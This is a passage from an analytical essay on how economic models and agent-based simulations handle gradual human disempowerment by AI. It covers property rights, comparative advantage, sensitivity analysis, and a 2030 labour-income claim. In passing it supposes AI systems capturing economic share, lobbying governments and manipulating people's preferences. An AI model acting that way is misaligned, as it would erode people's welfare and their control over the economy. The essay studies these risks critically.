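Lennox and Dixon's Australian model has a single household, which averages people who own many shares with people who own none. The 16.2 percent rise in that household's consumption therefore doesn't show whether people without shares gained anything. Lennox and Dixon also calculate a Gini coefficient for average wages across occupations, which rises only from 0.155 to 0.163. But this covers wages alone, and they suggest that the growing share of income going to capital may matter more.

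Most models also assume that owners keep what they own. Kulveit points out in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that it depends on the state's power and willingness to enforce it. Assuming secure ownership can therefore make proposals to give everyone shares in AI companies look safer than they are. A household that gets 40 percent of its income from shares and the rest from work can survive losing the shares, but one that gets 95 percent from shares probably can't. If each household had a 2 percent chance per year of losing its shares, only about 36 percent would still have them after 50 years. The assumption can also make a model too pessimistic, because it stops voters in the model from confiscating AI owners' property.

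A model with a benevolent government, like the planner in *GATE*, assumes that whoever runs the economy wants people to be well off. The effect of assuming a government with fixed policies is harder to predict. Companies can't capture such a government, so the model leaves out one route to disempowerment, but the government also can't raise taxes or break up a monopoly when things go wrong.

Economists usually treat AI as capital, like a tractor. But unlike a tractor, AI systems can make many decisions and learn new jobs, as workers can, and a company can still copy them like machines. Kulveit argues that copying undermines the common claim that comparative advantage will keep people employed. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. If she can run a copy of herself for $1 an hour, and the copy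 types ten times as fast as the secretary, she has no reason to pay him more than 10 cents an hour, and managing him may cost more than that. The theory of comparative advantage still holds in this case, but it doesn't guarantee him a wage he can live on.

Some economists have dropped the assumption that AI is only a tool. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes a scenario in which growth accelerates but AI itself captures a growing share of the economy, so people don't enjoy the gains. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek shows a human economy and an AI economy developing in parallel.

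If AI systems can spend money, GDP becomes a poor guide to how people are doing. Suppose GDP rises from 100 to 150, but AI systems use 60 of it for their own purposes. People are left with 90, which is 10 percent less than before, even though the economy has grown by half.

Counting only human consumption would reveal that loss but could still miss others. Economic models usually take people's preferences as given and count it as a gain when people get more of what they want. Kulveit compares people living alongside far more capable AI to a five-year-old, whose parents can easily change what she wants. If a firm's chatbot persuades a man to prefer chats with it to time with his friends, and the firm then supplies those chats cheaply, a standard model would record an improvement in his welfare.

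### How a model can create disempowerment

ABMs are more prone to the opposite error. The modeller writes each feedback, and a positive feedback will produce disempowerment if it is strong enough and nothing works against it. Sahoo's equation for human capacity is an extreme case because capacity could only fall. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance applies to several other models.

In the simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the labour share recovers from about 40 percent to about 60 percent as new human tasks, which counteract automation, become more plentiful. A modeller who left out new tasks could therefore attribute a large fall in the labour share to automation when much of it came from the omission.

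One model can contain errors in both directions. In Wossnig's model, the AI owner never lobbies the government, which probably makes the loss of influence look too small. Voters also never react to foreigners buying up the country, which probably makes the loss of capital look too large. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Adding counterforces by hand doesn't solve the problem either, because a modeller can make them strong enough to prevent any loss. Many computable general equilibrium (CGE) models already contain one, because they assume that wages adjust until everyone has a job.

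### Kulveit's criticism and the economists' reply

Kulveit argues more broadly that economists often leave such assumptions unstated, and that advanced AI would probably break them. An economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. He thinks the mathematics is usually right, but that choosing what to include is hard and decides the result. An economist may reach a conclusion by intuition and then pick a model that gives the same answer. With different intuitions, they could have found a model that gave a different answer.

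He illustrates the danger with a sum. Suppose an analysis relies on ten assumptions that could each reverse the result, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is

$$0.6^{10}\approx 0.006$$

or 0.6 percent.

The calculation overstates the problem. It treats the assumptions as independent, but if AI systems can own property, they can probably also spend money and lobby. Also, a wrong assumption that could reverse the result won't always reverse it. If each wrong assumption had a 50 percent chance of leaving the conclusion intact, the conclusion would survive about 11 percent of the time, which is still low enough to make the criticism serious.

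In the comments on *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit puts the chance that the central assumptions hold at about one in a thousand for Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and one in a hundred for *Capital in the 22nd Century*. These are personal judgements, and few economists would accept either number.

Economists have a reasonable defence for leaving political economy out of their models. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge the omission, say that their scenarios are not predictions, and attach no probabilities to them. A simple model also lets them isolate one mechanism. When they changed only how readily the supply of capital responds to its price, the average wage in the extreme scenario went from rising to falling. If they had also changed the government and the owners in the same run, they could not have told which change was responsible.

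Models can also show which assumptions lead to different forecasts. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the gap between modest and dramatic growth forecasts to different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how quickly it spreads and whether it speeds up innovation. Researchers can collect evidence on all three.

One commenter asked Kulveit which conclusions fail once AI systems can consume things or change what people want, since predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share seemed unaffected. The challenge is fair, because the critics have no estimated alternative and nobody has measured how much AI systems would spend or how far they could shift people's preferences. Kulveit thinks readers would often be better off concluding that the future economy is hard to think about, but governments still have to set taxes despite that uncertainty.

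Kulveit accepts narrow models when their limits are clearly marked. He objects when people use a narrow model to support a broad conclusion, often in a summary or social media post that drops the caveats. He is right, and varying the assumptions one at a time doesn't fully answer his objection. Korinek and colleagues can vary the supply of capital because their model includes it, but the model doesn't include how much capital AI systems own. Changing one assumption at a time also misses the effects of combining them. Weak property rights do limited harm while people live on wages, and living on dividends is safe while the state protects property, but people who live on dividends could be ruined if their property rights are weak.

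An economist who commented on the essay agreed with most of it and called publishing academic papers on transformative AI a nightmare. He wrote that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish. If this is common, agreement among published models is weaker evidence than it looks, because journals may have filtered out models with different results.

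### What sensitivity analysis can test

Global sensitivity analysis varies all of a model's uncertain numbers together and measures how much each one contributes to the spread of results. In a common version, the Sobol method, the index for input *i* is

$$S_i=\frac{E\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(Y\mid \text{all inputs except } i\right)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where *Y* is the result. To get the top line, the modeller fixes every other input, measures how much *Y* varies as input *i* changes, and averages this over the possible values of the others. *SSRCA* (2025), which compares ways of testing ABMs, uses this index because it also counts interactions between inputs.

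The earlier example of workers and owners shows what the method can miss. With a labour share of *s* and a tax rate of *t* on capital income, workers end up with

$$y=s+t(1-s)$$

of all income. Suppose *s* could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, and *t* anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The index is then about 74 percent for the labour share and 27 percent for the tax rate. (The total slightly exceeds 100 because both figures include the interaction.) Workers receive at least 52 percent of income in every run, which looks reassuring.

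If workers' political weight instead equals their labour share, the government taxes capital at only *t* multiplied by *s*. With the same ranges, workers can end up with as little as 26 percent. Varying *s* and *t* in the first formula would not have revealed this, because the two models differ in a rule about politics.

The ranges the modeller chooses for the inputs also affect the answer. If *t* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the index for the tax rate would rise from 27 to 77 percent, and taxes would appear to matter far more than the labour share. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) is about this problem, which is serious for AI because nobody knows the realistic range of many inputs.

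Sensitivity analysis is harder for ABMs because their results vary with random draws even when the inputs stay the same. The modeller has to separate this random variation from the effect of the inputs, which *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) sets out to do. The analysis also takes a great many runs. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) reports that researchers with computationally demanding models often skip it or do only part of it. In one case, researchers varied two to four of the 14 parameters in a COVID-19 model and still needed more than 10,000 simulations.

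Rules are harder to vary than numbers because some numbers matter only under certain rules. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) describes this problem in farming, where the dose of a fertiliser is irrelevant if the farmer never applies it. Similarly, the size of an AI system's lobbying budget matters only in a model where AI systems can lobby. A modeller can partly solve this by adding a switch that selects one of several rules at random, such as the four influence functions compared earlier. The result then depends on which rules the modeller includes and how likely they think each one is.

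Wossnig uses sensitivity analysis more than most modellers of automation. He finds that wealth inequality depends mainly on how widely and persistently returns differ between households, and much less on how people respond to taxes, though he warns that his sample was too small to measure the tax responses precisely. In a separate test, he varied one parameter at a time. The parameter that sets how far automation causes joblessness has the least evidence behind it, and varying it across its plausible range changed unemployment by more than 20 percentage points. In both tests, he kept the model's rule that firms can sell everything they produce.

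### One claim about 2030

Anthropic's public account of the extreme scenario contains the sentence "Total labor income is barely changed by 2030." The arithmetic is simple. GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share is about 45 percent instead of 60, so workers receive

$$0.45\times 1.32\approx 0.60$$

of what GDP would have been without AI, the same as before. Because the economy would have grown anyway, total pay is still about 7 percent higher than in mid-2026.

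The total does not show how much pay shifts among workers. Pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, counting the unemployed as earning nothing, while pay in other occupations rises by about half. Electricians would probably gain bargaining power and accountants would lose it.

Total labour income also depends on the assumed supply of capital. It would rise by about 17 percent if capital were unlimited. In Korinek and colleagues' run with scarce capital, multiplying the labour share by GDP gives a fall of about the same size. The "barely changed" result is in the middle of this wide range.

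The figure has some bearing on workers' influence, since it implies that as a group they could afford as much in union dues and political donations as they could have without AI. They could probably also still stop the economy by refusing to work, because the tasks in the model are poor substitutes for one another. If machines can't do the work that remains for people, production would nearly cease without them. So in the model the economy needs people even in the extreme scenario, but this result comes from the modellers' choice of elasticity and their decision to leave out rapid advances in robotics.

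Workers look worse off in relative terms. For every dollar workers earn, owners of capital earn 67 cents without AI and $1.21 with it. The model doesn't identify those owners, so the extra money could go to ordinary people's pension funds, to a few founders or to foreign investors. It also doesn't divide spending between consumption and investment, so it can't show whether production still follows what people want.

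Korinek and colleagues compare the cost of compensating cognitive workers to that of Social Security and Medicare combined, and say that transfers on this scale in response to technological change are unprecedented. Even if a government made them, a table of household incomes would not show whether people had earned the money or received it as a benefit. It would therefore miss whether society still needed people's work. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is mainly concerned with the loss of that need, and its author complains that many readers mistake the argument for one about inequality.

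### Questions to put to a simulation

These questions apply to any simulation that someone cites as showing or refuting gradual disempowerment:

1. Could the model have given the opposite answer? If people own everything by assumption, their continued ownership is not a finding. The same goes for a decline in human influence that no equation could reverse.
2. How does the model measure influence? If it uses wages, wealth or the labour share, its results are about income until someone provides evidence linking income to influence.
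3. Who owns the capital, and can they lose it? Check whether the owners include foreigners and AI systems, and whether anything in the model can take property away from people.
4. What would the government do if its citizens mattered less to it? If its behaviour would stay the same, the simulation can't test the political part of the hypothesis.
5. What works against each loss? Look for competition, new kinds of work, voters and strikes, and for evidence about how strong the modeller made them.
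6. Did the modeller vary the rules as well as the numbers?
7. Does the loss remain after the modeller removes its cause, or do people slowly recover?
8. What could happen in the next few years that would count against the model? A useful answer names a statistic, a date and a value.
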